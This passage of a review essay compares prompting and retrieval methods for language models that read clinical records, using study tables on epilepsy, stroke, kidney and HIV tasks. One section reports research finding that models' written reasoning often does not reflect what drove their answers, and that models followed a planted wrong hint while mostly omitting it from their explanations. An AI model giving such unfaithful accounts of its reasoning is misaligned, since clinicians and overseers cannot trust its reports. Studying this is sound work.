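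Other results fit this explanation. In the Medprompt study, written reasoning added 3.4 points to GPT-4's score on licensing questions. Ariel's team found large gains in mathematics, but a median gain of only 0.7 points on questions that combine facts from supplied Wikipedia passages. *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) tested Qwen3 models on assigning standard diagnosis codes to German descriptions of tumors, where reasoning can't supply a code the model doesn't remember. Turning on the reasoning mode often lowered their accuracy and made them more than 100 times slower.

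The explanation has gaps, however. Wu's overall scores average extraction tasks with diagnosis, classification and question answering, so they can't show whether the losses come mainly from extraction. Kim's team also measured whether an answer was right or invented, while Wu's team measured how well it agreed with a reference. A step-by-step answer could be more accurate and still match the reference less closely. Finally, four of Kim's seven tests require article titles and links, which depend on memory, so it isn't obvious why reasoning in steps should help with those.

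*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) compared results across more similar tasks. It asked three models about altered medical evidence, with and without a request to think step by step. The request made no meaningful difference when the models chose among several options, but when they answered freely without seeing the evidence, leaving out the request made them slightly worse at recognizing implausible treatments. The answer format can therefore affect the result even when the subject stays the same.

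A better test would ask one model questions about the same set of notes, some that need a single fact and some that need several facts combined. Doctors would then judge each claim against the notes, so that wording could not affect the score.

### The prompt compared with built-in reasoning

The effect of a step-by-step prompt poorly predicts the effect of using a reasoning model, which learned to reason in training. Wu's scores allow a direct comparison because the team tested the Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, using both step-by-step and answer-only prompts in each mode. The table gives the overall scores for the five largest versions. Answer-only scores missing from the published table are calculated from the step-by-step score and the change.

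| Qwen3 version | Mode off, answer only | Mode off, step by step | Mode on, answer only | Mode on, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 235B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 41.6 | 40.1 |
| 32B | 39.3 | 32.8 | 41.0 | 34.5 |
| 30B | 36.2 | 36.9 | 40.9 | 39.4 |
| 14B | 36.8 | 34.6 | 40.2 | 37.1 |
| 8B | 33.9 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 37.1 |

With the answer-only prompt, turning on the reasoning mode raised every score by 1.7 to 6.1 points, and it also helped the three smaller versions. But asking for written steps lowered four of the five scores with the mode off and all five with it on. These models did best when they reasoned first and then gave only the answer.

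The reasoning mode did not lower the scores, which is evidence against the idea that reasoning itself harms the reading of clinical text. The harm seems to come from writing an analysis as part of the reply, perhaps because the final answer then departs from the required wording or format. Training may also matter, since developers reward a reasoning model for steps that lead to right answers, while an ordinary model asked for steps may only imitate the form of an explanation.

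Built-in reasoning helps some models more than others. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) compares versions of an open medical model on HealthBench, a test of answers in health conversations. Reasoning raised the base model, Gemma-4-31B, by only 0.85 points on the hardest questions. After medical training, the reasoning version scored 9.61 points higher than the ordinary one.

Reasoning may also make models less likely to say that information is missing. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) found that Qwen's reasoning mode slightly raised accuracy on exam-style questions and made abstention a little less likely. *PhantomBench* (2026) found that reasoning models invented answers about things that don't exist more often than ordinary models. Reasoning models were more likely to abstain when asked whether the thing existed, but failed more often when the question assumed it did. However, the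 open model GPT-OSS-20B produced fewer hallucinations with a medium level of reasoning than with a low one.

Neither study used patient records, but the wording of a clinical question could have a similar effect. Unlike "Is any penicillin allergy documented?", the question "What reaction did the patient have to penicillin?" presupposes an allergy that appears nowhere in the sixty notes.

### Results on real records in 2026

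Basu tested both kinds of reasoning on 301 MedAlign questions, which clinicians wrote about real Stanford records. Each question was labeled with the number of reasoning steps it required. "What is the patient's current allergy list?" takes one step, while a summary of all specialist consultations that flags unresolved recommendations takes four. The table shows accuracy without extended reasoning, as judged by GPT-4o-mini.

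| Model | One step | Four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.6% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.8% | 23.5% |
| GPT-4o | 37.8% | 14.7% |

If writing out steps solves the problem of chained lookups, reasoning should help most on the questions with the most steps. Basu tried three forms of reasoning on Claude: its built-in reasoning with a limit of 3,000 tokens, the same with a limit five times higher, and a prompt that laid out four steps. None significantly reduced the drop in accuracy from simple to complex questions. Claude wrote more reasoning for complex questions, but the correlation was weak (0.31).

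Basu cut every record to 8,000 characters, or about 2,000 tokens, while the full records in MedAlign start at more than 9,000 tokens. According to a check of the shortened records, they contained enough information to answer 79% of the one-step questions and 93% to 95% of the rest. But 31% is a very low score for a current model on single facts, and the clinicians who wrote the reference answers had the whole record. Missing text may therefore have caused many of the errors, and reasoning could not have restored it.

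A smaller run gives a hint of how reasoning changes the type of error. On 22 questions that needed three steps, the results with and without chain of thought were:

| | Correct | Hallucination | Omission | Wrong conclusion from right facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without | 5 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| With | 7 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

Basu counted a refusal or an empty reply as an omission, so a shift from hallucination to omission might mean that the model more often declined to answer when it couldn't find the answer. For the penicillin question, that would be an improvement. But a change of two or three answers out of 22 could easily be due to chance.

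In other tests on records, Liao and colleagues also had mixed results with chain-of-thought prompts, as did AlMannaa's team with a reasoning model. None of these studies tested chain of thought on records of 100,000 tokens or more, a length now common at Stanford.

### Whether the stated steps drive the answer

Reasoning steps might help a doctor check an answer even when they don't improve it. That depends partly on whether the stated reasons actually produced the answer. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

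Each model gave an answer and up to five reasoning steps, and each step had to quote the part of the question it relied on. The researchers then replaced one quoted passage at a time with "[REDACTED]" and asked the question again. They counted a step as causal if the answer changed, which happened for only about 10% of steps. Accuracy, initially between 86% and 92%, fell by only 1 to 5 percentage points.

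Afolabi's team takes this as a sign that the models often justify an answer after the fact. But the test removes evidence from the question, not from the written reasoning, so it can't show directly whether the model used its steps. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* points out that removing one step at a time also can't distinguish a step the model didn't need from one that other evidence duplicates. Exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a doctor who lost one would usually give the same answer.

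The metformin question shows why good reasoning can still have a low share of causal steps. A sound chain cites four passages: the 2019 list, the clinic's decision and the two later lists. Hiding the decision should reverse the answer, but hiding any one of the lists should leave it unchanged. Even a perfect reader's chain would therefore have one causal step in four.

The paper also reports that removing steps corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right answers wrong. This is weak evidence because the models made so few mistakes to begin with. GPT-5, the only model for which the difference was statistically significant, had answered just eight questions wrong.

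A second experiment is more convincing because we know what changed the models' answers. The researchers added a line to each question stating that a particular option was correct. When this hint was wrong, the models still chose that option 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, but GPT-5's and Gemini's almost never did.

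Models can be expected to follow such a direct hint, since they learn to rely on what users tell them. A subtler influence, making B the answer to all three solved examples, had almost no effect on how often the models chose B. Still, a doctor can easily give a direct hint by accident, for example by asking "She's still on metformin, isn't she?" A model might agree and cite the two copied lists as its reason, without mentioning the question's wording.

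### Checking an answer against the record

A clinician should therefore read the steps as claims to check, not as an account of how the model reached its answer. This makes quotations and dates more useful than fluent explanation. In the chain where the clinic "lowers" the dose, a doctor who opens the 2023 note will see the word "stopped". If a chain mentions a made-up course of amoxicillin in 2021, a search of the record for the drug will find nothing.

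People don't always check a model's output, even after training. NEJM Clinician summarizes a randomized trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases. They could consult suggestions from GPT-4o, and about 70% did. The researchers had inserted serious errors into one group's suggestions, and that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial didn't compare advice with and without written steps, so it doesn't show whether steps make such errors easier to catch or more persuasive.

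Readers without medical training may have even more trouble. Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians and ten laypeople rate the three models' answers to 30 patients' questions. The physicians saw clear differences in quality, but the laypeople rated all three models about equally.

Checking every step also can't reveal a note that the model never mentioned. Suppose the model correctly quotes the 2019 medication list and the two later copies, then concludes that the patient takes metformin. The answer is wrong because the chain leaves out the kidney clinic's note. To catch this, the doctor has to search the record for metformin and its brand names, independently of the model's answer.

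## How the prompting methods fare in medical specialties

A model that reads general hospital notes well may struggle with a specialist's notes. Specialists use terms that seldom appear in public text, such as "version to the right" for a seizure that forces the head and eyes to the right. They also grade findings on scales that change over time. The TICI scale, which describes how well blood flows after doctors remove a clot from a brain artery, dates from 2003, and new versions followed in 2013 and 2019. Guidelines differ between countries, and experts often disagree about the right label for the same patient.

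Solved examples could teach a model a local scale or labeling rule, and written reasoning could help it connect a symptom to a cause. The best test of both methods comes from epilepsy, because researchers have tried them there on short seizure descriptions and on real clinic notes.

### Where a seizure begins

When drugs don't control epilepsy, surgeons can sometimes cure it by removing the part of the brain where the seizures start. What the patient does or feels during a seizure gives an early clue to the location. Lip-smacking, for example, points to the temporal lobe. In *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives*, Dani, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave 1,269 seizure descriptions to eight models from 2023 and 2024. For each description, the models estimated how likely each of seven brain regions was to be the source. The correct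 answer was the region whose removal had left the patient free of seizures.

These descriptions were short phrases from published cases, such as "clonic jerks of right arm", rather than patient notes. The researchers had already corrected the spelling and removed uninformative words.

The few-shot prompt contained five solved cases. In the version with expert reasoning, the cases also included an epilepsy specialist's reasoning. For voting, a model answered five times and software chose the answer closest to the median. The table shows F1 scores that Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reprinted in *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI*, in percent and weighted by how common each region is. Always naming the most common region would score 38.2.

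| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Chain of thought | Examples with expert reasoning | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 52.3 | 50.8 | 52.3 | 51.7 | 53.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 38.2 | 48.1 | 49.1 | 51.5 | 51.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 51.7 | 45.4 | 52.8 | 52.6 | 50.5 |
| Qwen-72B | 39.2 | 44.3 | 45.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 38.5 | 39.8 | 42.1 | 39.9 | 41.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 39.8 | 50.1 | 49.2 | 48.0 | 48.7 |
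| OpenBioLLM-70B (medical) | 38.6 | 46.6 | 52.2 | 50.0 | 53.1 |
| Med42-70B (medical) | 45.1 | 31.1 | 46.7 | 45.1 | 47.6 |

With a zero-shot prompt, five of the eight models scored no higher, or barely higher, than they would have by always naming the most common region. Other prompting methods raised their scores markedly. Chain of thought was the only method that lowered no model's score, and it raised OpenBioLLM's by 13.6 points. This is good evidence that written reasoning can help when a model must connect a symptom with medical knowledge, as in the exam-based tests by Kim's team. Many of the tasks used by Wu's team instead required copying an answer from the text.

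However, the typical gain was smaller than the paper suggests. Dani and colleagues report median improvements of 6.5 points for few-shot prompting and 9.5 to 10 points for the other methods, but these figures are differences between the median scores under each prompt. When the gain is calculated for each model separately, the median is about 3 points for few-shot prompting and just under 5 for each of the other methods. Models that started near the baseline gained most, while GPT-4 gained 1.2 points at best.

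The paper's abstract also reports that reasoning guided by a clinician gave the most consistent improvements. Examples with expert reasoning beat examples without it for seven of the eight models, but they beat a plain instruction to reason step by step for only two, GPT-3.5 and Qwen. A hospital that pays a specialist to write out reasoning might therefore gain little over adding a one-sentence instruction to the prompt.

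GPT-4 scored 52.3 zero-shot and two neurologists scored 48.8 and 46.8, but this doesn't show that GPT-4 is better at the task. The neurologists, who co-wrote the paper, rated only 81 descriptions, so their scores have a margin of error of roughly 11 points either way. In practice, they would also have brain scans and electrical recordings to go on.

### Right region, wrong reasons

Mixtral and GPT-4 had almost the same F1 score with chain-of-thought prompting, but their explanations differed greatly in quality. One clinician on Dani's team reviewed 81 explanations from each model without knowing which model wrote them.

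| Share of explanations | GPT-4 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 57% | 30% |
| With wrongly recalled knowledge | 17% | 43% |
| With faulty reasoning | 21% | 38% |

For the phrase "right upper limb ballistic-like movement", both models correctly chose the frontal lobe. But Mixtral chose the right frontal lobe, which is the wrong side because the left half of the brain controls the right arm. Scoring by region alone gives that answer full credit.

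The prompt also asked for sources, and two of the authors checked whether the titles and author names were real. GPT-4's citations were accurate 76% of the time and Mixtral's 19%. An invented citation is a factuality error that is particularly misleading because a doctor may take a reference as a sign that someone has checked the claim.

Yuan and colleagues repeated the task in October 2026 with seven open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Chain of thought raised six models' F1 scores, while three handwritten examples raised three scores, lowered three and left GLM-4's unchanged. Based on the published counts for each region, a program that always answered "temporal lobe" would get exactly the same score as GLM-4, so the examples probably changed none of GLM-4's answers.

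The team then tested two refinements to reduce bias. The first shuffled the seven regions each time a model answered, because models can favor an option based on its place in a list. The second replaced the fixed examples, which can be a poor match for a new case, with the three most similar descriptions in the database and their correct regions. The table shows F1 scores, and the last column compares the accuracy of the full combination with that of ordinary voting.

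| Model | Voting | Similar examples, one answer | Voting, shuffled regions | Voting with both | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 51.7 | 55.1 | 52.5 | 55.1 | −0.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.6 | 53.6 | 44.0 | 54.4 | +8.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 43.4 | 53.4 | 44.7 | 51.9 | −3.2 |
| Phi-4 | 52.5 | 53.0 | 41.7 | 54.2 | +0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B | 39.5 | 40.6 | 40.0 | 45.8 | +1.0 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B (medical) | 41.3 | 34.2 | 41.2 | 37.7 | −18.1 |
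| Med42-8B (medical) | 46.8 | 49.1 | 46.2 | 48.9 | −8.8 |

Shuffling the regions made little difference to most models but lowered Phi-4's score by almost 11 points. Using similar examples had a larger effect, but only Mistral's accuracy rose significantly with the combination. F1 and accuracy can move in opposite directions because 56% of the cases began in the temporal lobe. A model that always answers "temporal lobe" has an accuracy of 56% but an F1 of only about 40.

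The similar examples may also have helped because some were near copies of the test case. More than a third of the descriptions shared their exact wording with another entry, so a search could return a near copy with its answer attached. A simple program that used no language model, and took its answer from the most similar descriptions, scored 55.7, higher than any of the seven models with any prompt. Its score fell to 50.4 when the researchers kept identical descriptions together, so that none could serve as an example for its own copy, and to 49.0 when they kept cases from the same publication together. They did not rerun the language models under these conditions, so the models' gains are probably overstated.

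In 66 of the 154 groups of identical descriptions, different cases had different brain regions as the answer, so no method could get every case right from the words alone. All the models did poorly on the rarest regions, and accuracy was often close to zero for the insula, the hypothalamus and the cingulate gyrus.

Invented sources remained a problem. Qwen gave a source every time, but only 43% of its sources matched the team's bibliography, and only 3% of Gemma's did. Some of the unmatched sources may have been real papers missing from the bibliography. About 93% of the sources from the two medical models matched, but those models gave a source in only 13% and 22% of their answers. A hospital would need to know both how often a model gives sources and how many of them match, because a model can avoid invented references by seldom giving any.

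### Examples in real epilepsy notes

Solved examples had opposite effects in two studies of real notes. In *Extracting epilepsy-related information from unstructured clinic letters using large language models*, Fang, Holgate and colleagues (2025) tested five open models from 2023 and 2024 on 280 letters from King's College Hospital in London, one per patient. The models had to find the types of epilepsy and seizure, any related symptoms and current epilepsy drugs. As in the metformin question, past drugs didn't count.

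Each example was an entire letter with its answers. For each task, the table shows the F1 score (from 0 to 1) of the combination of model and method that the team chose for this test, and the score of one epilepsy specialist measured against another. The chosen combination was the best one without examples on every task except related symptoms, where Mistral scored slightly higher (0.63).

| Task | Model | No examples | One letter | Four letters | Specialist |
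|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy type | Llama 2 13B | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| Seizure type | Llama 2 13B | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Current drugs | Mixtral | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Related symptoms | Llama 2 7B | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.64 |

Fang and colleagues suggest that the extraction tasks were too complex for a few examples and that long examples can be difficult to process. Llama 2 accepts only about 4,000 tokens, whereas Mixtral accepts far more and its scores fell much less. But one example letter lowered scores about as much as four did, so length may not fully explain the drop. The models may also have repeated the example patient's answer, but the published scores can't show whether they did.

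Adding an intermediate step also reduced accuracy for one model. When Llama 2 13B had to summarize a letter before listing the drugs, the share of current drugs it found fell from 95% to 21%. The same step raised Mixtral's share from 77% to 96%.

Assigning a role to the model also had mixed results. In Dani's study, telling GPT-4 that it was an expert epileptologist, instead of an AI assistant, raised its score by 13.7%. On the London letters, a similar instruction made almost no difference for epilepsy type and lowered the scores on the other three tasks. A role may make a model rely more on epilepsy knowledge from its training, which helps less when the answer is already in the letter.

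In *Automated epilepsy and seizure type phenotyping with pre-trained language models*, Chang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found a more useful role for examples. They tested a small reasoning model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, on 309 notes from the University of Pennsylvania's epilepsy clinics. The table shows the model's agreement with the final labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The last column shows agreement between pairs of specialists.

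| Task | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Between specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy type, three categories | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Epilepsy type, six categories | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Seizure type, two categories | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Seizure type, three categories | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.40 |

Few-shot examples helped with seizure type, where the specialists disagreed most, but made no real difference for epilepsy type. They probably helped because they showed how the team labels ambiguous notes, which a model can't work out from medical knowledge. But the confidence intervals with and without examples overlap, and the researchers refined their prompts by studying the model's errors.

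The model's higher scores also don't show that it reads notes better than a specialist. Chang's team checked the model's labels against ones that several experts had agreed on together, but checked each specialist's labels against those of a single colleague, who could be wrong too.

A smaller test suggests that one example may be enough. According to the review *Large language models for neurology*, GPT-4 classified seizures as epileptic or functional, which look similar but have different causes, from 41 patients' own descriptions. Its balanced accuracy was 57% without examples and 64% with one, and further examples didn't help. Three neurologists averaged 71%. Among 41 patients, the gain from the example amounts to about three cases.

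The epilepsy studies support using expert-written examples mainly when the examples are short and show a local rule. Similarly, examples in the lung-cancer radiology study improved style more than correctness.

### The wrong side in stroke reports

Fine-tuning on 1,900 examples did not stop models from inventing details about stroke treatment. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* used real German reports on thrombectomy, the removal of a clot from a brain artery. Training on 1,900 reports and their conclusions changed the models' weights, and the models then wrote conclusions for 100 new reports. Two radiologists reviewed conclusions from the four best models and found hallucinations in 23% to 25% of them.

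About 45% of these hallucinations named the wrong side of the body and 31% the wrong vessel. The paper suggests that models combine such terms incorrectly because the reports repeat them so often. A conclusion with "left" in place of "right" still reads normally, so a doctor would have to open the full report to catch the mistake.

The models also left out important events. In the 53 reports with relevant additional information, such as a complication, they mentioned it only 25% to 38% of the time. In one case, the patient had a small bleed during the procedure, but the models wrote that there had been no complication. Like "no known drug allergies" for the invented patient, this is a reassuring stock phrase that the record doesn't support. Some of the doctors' conclusions used for training were incomplete, which may have taught the models to omit such details.

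The prompt explained every grade of the current TICI scale, but the models gave the right grade in only 66% to 71% of the 83 reports that contained one to check against. Defining a scale therefore doesn't ensure that a small model applies it correctly. The study did not compare zero-shot, few-shot and chain-of-thought prompts. Its prompt did not include an example conclusion, and the paper suggests that adding one might have made the output more consistent.

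### Exam questions on kidney disease and HIV

Studies of kidney disease and HIV test models' knowledge of these specialties, but not how well the models read a patient's record. In *Performance of Reasoning and Comparator Large Language Models on Nephrology Multiple-choice Questions*, Kitano, Masaki and colleagues (2026) tested models on 209 questions that Japanese kidney specialists answer to renew their certification.

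| Model | All questions | General knowledge | Patient cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.9% | 73.9% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5 (reasoning model) | 87.6% | 88.3% | 86.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.7% | 64.0% | 61.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning model) | 83.7% | 85.6% | 81.6% |

Kitano's team did not turn reasoning on and off within one model, so the study can't show how much of the reasoning models' improvement comes from reasoning. These models are also newer and probably know more. GPT-4o did worse on patient cases than on general knowledge, and GPT-5 almost closed that gap, as one would expect if reasoning helped. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's largest gain over the older Gemini, 24 points, was on questions of pure recall.

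All four models missed the same 15 questions, many of which depended on Japanese guidelines or statistics. In one, the models counted obesity as a major risk factor for patients with high blood pressure, as international standards do, although the 2019 Japanese guideline does not. The prompt could supply such a rule in a sentence.

For *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues (2026) wrote or adapted 63 open questions, ranging from basic facts to invented patient cases. GPT-4o graded the answers from 0 to 5. Nine models averaged 4.06 for recalling knowledge, 3.75 for understanding the question and 3.59 for reasoning, not counting a tenth, very small model included as a check. Scores for recalling knowledge stayed high even on the complex cases.

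Part of this difference may come from the grader, GPT-4o. Four clinicians also graded nine of the answers, and GPT-4o tended to give lower scores than they did for how well a model had understood the question. It was too lenient about safety, scoring answers 1.22 points higher than the clinicians on average.

Misleading context lowered many of the models' scores. The researchers added remarks to the patient cases, for example that the doctor had recently diagnosed lung cancer in someone with similar symptoms. The average score of NVLM-D-72B, a general model, fell from 5 to 2.6 on the question with that remark. Across all the altered cases, the models' average scores fell by at most 0.32 points. Ruled-out diagnoses in a long record could distract a model in the same way.

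### Whether medical training helps

Medical models did not consistently beat general ones on the HIV questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model, scored highest, while the medical models Med42 and Meditron, each with 70 billion parameters, scored in the middle. These models also differ in age, size and design, so a fairer test of medical training compares a medical model with the general model it came from. MedGemma-27B scored 4.38 for knowledge and 3.87 for reasoning, while Gemma 3-27B, its general version, scored 3.94 and 3.51.

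In the seizure study, OpenBioLLM-70B and Med42-70B can likewise be compared with Llama 3, the model both were built on. OpenBioLLM scored 3.0 points higher than Llama 3 with chain of thought and 4.4 points higher with voting, but lower with zero-shot and few-shot prompts. Med42 beat Llama 3 only with the zero-shot prompt. It fell 19 points behind when the prompt included examples, possibly because medical training had made it worse at following an unfamiliar format. A hospital that tested these models with a single prompt could therefore choose the wrong model.

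The evidence for medical training is stronger for newer models. Warner and colleagues found that recent medical models nearly always improved on the general models they came from, and that the 32-billion-parameter Baichuan-M2 beat some much larger general models. General models from OpenAI and Google still scored highest. In *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Buskila (2026) kept the prompt and model size constant and found that medical training raised a small Gemma model's accuracy by 6.8 points, to 53.3%.

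The gains from medical training may not last, because general models improve so quickly. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that medical training raised two models' scores by about 17% and 20% relative to the models they started from. But Qwen3-8B, a newer general model with no medical training, had the highest average score in the comparison.

Medical training may help more in some specialties than in others. In *MEDSYN* (2026), a test of complex cases with images, medical models averaged 64.1% on heart and lung cases, compared with 60.0% for commercial general models and 46.2% for open general models about ten times larger. This was the best result for medical models among eight groups of specialties, so some of the advantage may be due to chance.

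Medical training doesn't necessarily help a model with specialist vocabulary. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a medical version of Llama-3.1-8B with the general version on two tests of medical jargon. The medical version did worse on both and was more overconfident about specialist terms. The researchers traced this to training that had put too much weight on the parts of the model that respond to jargon, without reorganizing the model's knowledge.

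The most relevant comparison for long clinical records is *MedMeta* (2026), which had models write the conclusions of reviews that combine several medical studies. When the models had to rely on memory, model judges rated MedGemma's conclusions significantly higher than Gemma's. When the models received source material, neither the model judges nor human experts found a significant difference. A doctor who asks about the invented patient's metformin gives the model the notes along with the question, so medical training would probably help it less with finding the kidney clinic's decision than with knowing why an eGFR of 25 made that decision necessary.

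## Whether retrieval, outside checking or several models do better

Prompting methods leave the record unchanged and rely on one model to read it correctly. A hospital can also shorten what the model reads, by selecting passages or condensing the record, or use other models to check or discuss the answer. These methods need more software than prompting, although a shorter input can make each query cheaper.

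### Selected passages or full notes

Myers, Dligach and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation vs. Long-Context Input for Clinical Reasoning over EHRs*, tested retrieval on hospital stays of at least a week. The notes averaged 74,000 to 108,000 tokens per stay, far more than in most studies of few-shot or chain-of-thought prompting. Three models worked on 200 stays for each of three tasks:

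- listing the patient's scans with their dates;
- giving the start and end dates of each antibiotic used against the main infection;
- listing the diagnoses that mattered most during the stay.

In one condition, software cut the notes into overlapping passages of 128 tokens and ranked them by how close they were in meaning to a short query, such as "What antibiotics is the patient taking?" The model then received the top 20, 40 or 60 passages (60 passages come to about 8,000 tokens). In the other condition, it received the most recent notes, up to a limit that ranged from 3,000 to 128,000 tokens. The instructions were the same in both conditions, so differences in score reflect the difference in input.

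The table gives scores out of 100. For scans and diagnoses they are F1 scores, and for antibiotics they measure how much the model's dates overlap with the correct ones.

| Task | Model | 60 passages | Recent notes, 8,000 tokens | Recent notes, 64,000 | Recent notes, 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans | GPT-4o-mini | 64.0 | 18.5 | 58.0 | 66.4 |
| Scans | o4-mini | 73.5 | 22.2 | 68.2 | 77.0 |
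| Scans | DeepSeek-R1 | 75.3 | 23.3 | 68.9 | 77.1 |
| Antibiotics | GPT-4o-mini | 51.8 | 42.8 | 53.9 | 50.7 |
| Antibiotics | o4-mini | 58.6 | 55.3 | 66.0 | 61.1 |
| Antibiotics | DeepSeek-R1 | 61.1 | 55.5 | 61.8 | 62.3 |
| Diagnoses | GPT-4o-mini | 38.1 | 38.6 | 39.5 | 39.2 |
| Diagnoses | o4-mini | 39.8 | 41.4 | 41.9 | 41.3 |
| Diagnoses | DeepSeek-R1 | 39.8 | 41.8 | 38.3 | 38.5 |

Retrieval more than tripled the scores on scans compared with using the last 8,000 tokens, which is the same amount of text. Much of that gain was predictable, because scans happen throughout a stay and the last 8,000 tokens cover only the end of it. In the more useful comparison, with 128,000 tokens, retrieval scored within 4 points on every task while using a small fraction of the text, so it mainly saved money and did little for accuracy. On diagnoses, no choice of input made much difference, perhaps because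 doctors disagree about which diagnoses matter.

The study did not count hallucinations, but the share of listed scans that did not match the hospital's procedure records is a rough substitute. Retrieval did not reliably lower this share. For o4-mini, it was 15% with 60 retrieved passages and 9% with 128,000 tokens of notes. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 14% and 15%.

A search can also miss relevant information. When it returned 20 passages, they lacked the relevant information for 32% of the antibiotics. In 22% of the these cases that the team analyzed, the full notes lacked it too, most often because another hospital had started the treatment.

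For the invented patient, a search for metformin would probably return all four mentions together, which should make the kidney clinic's decision easier to notice than among sixty notes. The penicillin question is harder because this kind of search returns a fixed number of passages even when none is relevant. The model would then receive text about other drugs, which would not show whether the record lacked the answer or the search had missed it.

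### What a condensed history loses

Some systems condense a record once and answer every later question from the short version. *ClinTraceBench* (Wang, Zhao and Zhao, 2026) compared eight ways of presenting a patient's history, including giving the model no history. A language model turned each patient's diagnoses, laboratory results and treatments from the MIMIC-IV tables into a conversation with a clinician covering several visits, which produced 385 usable dialogues. Four models then answered 6,271 questions.

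The table shows the range of scores across the four models, in percent. Mem0 and A-Mem are memory systems, which extract facts or short notes from a text and search them later.

| What the model received | Laboratory value on a given date | Treatment given | Unanswerable questions declined | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 78–84 | 87–97 | 70–91 | 63–71 |
| Five visits found by search | 74–80 | 86–94 | 71–92 | 60–70 |
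| Table of each visit | 89–92 | 51–69 | 44–66 | 58–60 |
| Mem0 | 49–52 | 54–73 | 73–94 | 52–56 |
| A-Mem | 42–49 | 44–65 | 73–97 | 51–55 |
| Summary of 500 tokens | 35–36 | 35–51 | 74–94 | 46–50 |
| Last visit only | 12–16 | 14–37 | 88–99 | 42–47 |

Every model scored highest overall with the full history. Models given the tables did better at looking up laboratory values but worse on treatments, and they answered about half of the unanswerable questions. Models given only the last visit declined nearly all of these, but they also failed on most of the questions that could be answered from the full history, so their declining isn't a sign of good judgment.

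The summaries and memories preserved connections between facts least well. The researchers inserted sentences in which a physician linked a finding to a diagnosis, then had software build the summaries and memories from the expanded text. Models working from these short versions recovered at most 5.3% of the links. With the full history, they correctly answered 87% to 94% of a balanced set of yes-or-no questions about such links.

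The kidney clinic's reason for stopping metformin is a link of this kind. A summary might keep "eGFR 25" and "metformin" but drop the sentence that connects them, leaving the model little evidence against the later lists. A longer summary might not help, since doubling the limit to 1,000 tokens did not remove the losses on questions that span several visits.

Even with the full history, accuracy was only 26% to 47% when the question was whether a laboratory value had risen, fallen or stayed stable over several visits. These dialogues are also tidier than real notes. The retrieval scores may be inflated because the search returned five whole visits, which would be the entire history for a patient with five or fewer.

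### Putting a cancer record in order first

A condensed record may work better if it keeps events in order. Li, Liang and colleagues, in *CliCARE*, describe a system from 2026 that restructures cancer records before the main model reads them:

1. A small language model picks the most informative sentences from the older records and keeps the latest note.
2. Software extracts events such as diagnoses, treatments and scans, and links them in a dated graph.
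3. The system compares the patient's sequence of events with the treatment paths in clinical guidelines, and a language model chooses the path that fits best.
4. The main model uses the result to write a summary and a treatment recommendation.

The team tested CliCARE on records from a cancer hospital in Liaoning, China, and on records of cancer patients in MIMIC. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the main model, average summary ratings rose from 2.74 out of 5 with standard retrieval to 4.98 with CliCARE on the Chinese records, and from 3.56 to 4.40 on the MIMIC records. MedRAG, a more elaborate retrieval method, was a stronger competitor than standard retrieval. It scored 4.47 on the Chinese records, below CliCARE, and 4.48 on the MIMIC records, slightly above it.

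Three language models gave these ratings, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which therefore helped grade its own work. The models' ratings correlated with those of three oncologists at about 0.7. The models rated completeness, clinical soundness and usefulness as well as factual accuracy, so their ratings can't show how much the system reduced hallucination. The records were fairly short, averaging between about 4,000 and 9,400 tokens depending on the length group.

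CliCARE depends on its first step to keep the sentence in which a doctor stops a drug, as does the recitation method that Du's team tested.

### Checking each claim against the record

An outside checker tests the model's finished answer without changing its input. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) splits both the answer and the patient's notes into short statements. For each statement in the answer, a search finds the most relevant statements from the notes, with their dates and note types. A model judge, Llama 3.1 70B, then labels the answer's statement as supported, not supported or not addressed.

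In one example, a model summarized the hospital stay of a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. VeriFact found support for 27 of the summary's 30 claims. According to the summary, doctors intubated him because of worsening septic shock, but according to the nursing notes, they intubated him for a procedure. The summary also mentioned vomiting, which did not appear in the retrieved notes.

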